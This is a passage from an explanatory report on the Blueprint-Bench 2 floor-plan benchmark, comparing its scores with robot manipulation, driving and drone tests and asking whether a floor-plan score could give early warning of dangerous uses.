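This agreement also makes it less certain that better spatial reasoning explains the September jump. If the models of early 2026 made layout errors even when given the design, some of their wrong doors on Blueprint-Bench 2 may also have been drawing errors. Better drawing would then explain part of the jump, but probably not all of it, because Blueprint-Bench plans are much simpler to draw.

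FloorplanQA, a test by Rodionov and colleagues, gives models layouts as structured text, so they don't have to read photographs or draw. The leading models still struggled to work out free floor area. Agents on Blueprint-Bench 2 don't need to calculate free floor area, but they do need to compare the areas of rooms, so a model that read every photograph correctly and drew neatly could still lose a lot of points through weak geometry. Tools should help, because once an agent has estimated a room's dimensions, it can leave the arithmetic to code.

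### Moving through space and handling objects

Backlund tested floor plans because spatial reasoning seemed a reasonable precursor to robots that work. Some people drew the same connection in September, soon after GPT-6 Astra's release. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the model's skill at building 3D models on a computer led people to ask whether it could also control robots. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes, and after five attempts the model produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture.

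In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models more systematically by having them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a toy piano and watering plants. GPT-6.2 Astra, which also leads Blueprint-Bench 2, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

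The robot test separates learning from testing more cleanly than Blueprint-Bench 2, where the two overlap. A model first practices each task five times in different scenes and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then does the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a copy of the same files. A bad note from practice can still hurt its performance in every scored scene, but a mistake made in one scored scene can't affect the next.

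Navigation, the task most like using a floor plan, was the easiest. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode without moving a package. Astra was also perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

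A floor-plan score is therefore unlikely to predict which model would make the most useful household robot. All the models could find their way to a goal, and the differences between them came largely from precise hand movements, which Blueprint-Bench 2 doesn't test. But walking to a goal is easier than finding a kitchen three rooms away. A harder navigation test, with several rooms and closed doors, might reveal differences between the models and show whether those that draw better floor plans get lost less often.

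Progress with real robots has also been fast. XDOF, a robotics company, had models operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. Its floor plans improved too, but the two abilities may have little in common, since handling a T-shirt involves tracking an object that changes shape and drawing a floor plan does not.

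Other robot tests give much lower scores. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that Fable and Astra both scored zero in physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, which is based on real jobs such as making coffee and working a cash register. A success rate on one set of tasks is therefore not a reliable measure of robot work in general.

Driving depends more on knowing where things are than on manual skill. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let models steer, accelerate and brake a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones, with a human supervisor ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra covered 49% of the course on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1, which had a lower floor-plan score than Astra, got no further than 45% in three attempts.

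Two models and five attempts are far too few to establish a link between driving and floor plans. Unlike Blueprint-Bench 2, which gives a mirrored floor plan full marks, the driving test penalizes confusing left and right, because a driver who does so leaves the course. These models are also slow. Astra took 5 minutes and 22 seconds to drive about 135 meters, roughly a third of walking pace.

Overall progress on robot benchmarks sped up at about the same time as progress on the floor-plan record. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks. On five that the company has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the subject,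 but XDOF's results show a similar trend.

Floor-plan and robot results could have improved at the same time because of a common cause, such as better visual training or more capable models in general. The timing doesn't show that better floor-plan reasoning made the robots better. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the floor-plan test, the humanoid test and Humanity's First Exam, but a model that is stronger at everything would also lead all three.

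### Why a model built for robots scored 0

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, scored at or below the random baseline on Blueprint-Bench 2. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, or reasoning about the physical world in which a robot acts. The result suggests that drawing floor plans and robot work don't depend on the same skill.

One likely explanation is that the model is bad at long agent tasks. A model trained mainly to interpret a robot's camera and choose the next action may have had little training in writing drawing code or keeping useful notes, so it could understand a room well and still submit an unreadable plan.

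General ability may matter more than robot training. Four general models also scored 0 on Andon Labs' leaderboard, and later models in the same families all did much better. If Google built Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on a model about as capable as Gemini 3 Flash, one of those four, a score of 0 would be expected even without robot training, and would show only that the training didn't help.

Robots may also need a different kind of spatial reasoning. To pick up a cup, a robot has to locate the handle precisely in its current view, and the robot can move if something blocks its camera. An agent on Blueprint-Bench 2 can ignore exact positions, but it has to remember what it saw in one room while it looks at another, and it can't take more photographs. Training for tasks like picking up a cup might do little to help an agent draw floor plans.

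Because scores are cut off at 0, the model's score doesn't show how badly it did. Andon Labs could learn more by asking the model a few direct questions, such as whether two photographs show the same doorway or which of two rooms is larger. Good answers would suggest that the model had failed at the agent work, while poor ones would suggest that it had failed at the spatial reasoning.

Robot-specific training no longer guarantees an advantage even at controlling robots. Playground ranks general language models first and second for robot control, ahead of every system designed for it. The score of 0 is therefore weak evidence that drawing floor plans and controlling robots are unrelated skills, though it does show that a model meant for robots can fail Blueprint-Bench 2 completely.

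### How much warning a floor-plan score could give

Petersson and colleagues gave a safety reason for their benchmark. They wrote that spatial intelligence is not dangerous in itself but is a prerequisite for dangerous uses such as military robotics, and that people risk being unprepared without a broad range of evaluations.

If they are right about the prerequisite, a low score should be reassuring, because a model without the skill couldn't be used in that way. A high score would be less informative, since a military robot also needs many other abilities. But a low score on Blueprint-Bench 2 doesn't reliably mean that a model lacks the spatial skills a weapon needs, because bad notes or faulty drawing code can also cause one. This may be why Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 scored 0.

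Some weapons hardly need the skill that the benchmark measures. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone selected its own target on July 6 and killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Its onboard computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module far too small to run the leading models on Andon Labs' leaderboard. It presumably ran compact software that recognizes and follows targets. That task doesn't require working out how the rooms of a building connect, so nobody could have predicted this attack from floor-plan scores.

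Even for general models, human-level floor plans came too late to serve as a warning that a model could use a drone for surveillance. On September 21, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass Andon Labs' drone test and could operate a drone to watch people without human help. Its floor-plan score was then 85% of the human baseline. The first model to match that baseline, Gemini 4 Carbon, did so five weeks later.

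An alarm set at a lower score might have worked, but nobody could have known in advance which score to choose. Astra's record floor-plan score looked like part of a fairly steady rise, and nothing in that rise indicated when a model could first pass the drone test.

High scores could also make some dangers look greater than they are. Gorpynich (2026) argues in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* that drones need decisions within milliseconds and models small enough to run at least partly on board. The models at the top of the leaderboard are large and slow. This matters less for a drone like Gorpynich's, which accepts simple commands such as flying forward a set distance, because a large model can choose where to go while faster software keeps the aircraft steady.

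The score is most relevant to misuse inside buildings. A model that turns photographs into accurate plans could help a burglar or an armed group prepare to enter a home from its property listing, even without a robot. People can already work out a home's layout from photographs, but a model would be faster and could work through thousands of listings.

The advantage is less clear for robots entering a building. A robot with its own sensors can map the rooms as it moves, as many robot vacuum cleaners do with dedicated software. Inferring a layout from photographs would be useful mainly before the robot enters, and a mirror-image plan would then be misleading.

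As a warning, Blueprint-Bench 2 has the practical advantage of needing no aircraft, test site or safety crew. Andon Labs can therefore run it on a new model before release, as it evidently did with Carbon, and a large jump in the score could prompt the slower and more expensive drone tests. To test this approach, the company could check across many models whether a particular floor-plan score usually comes before success with a drone.
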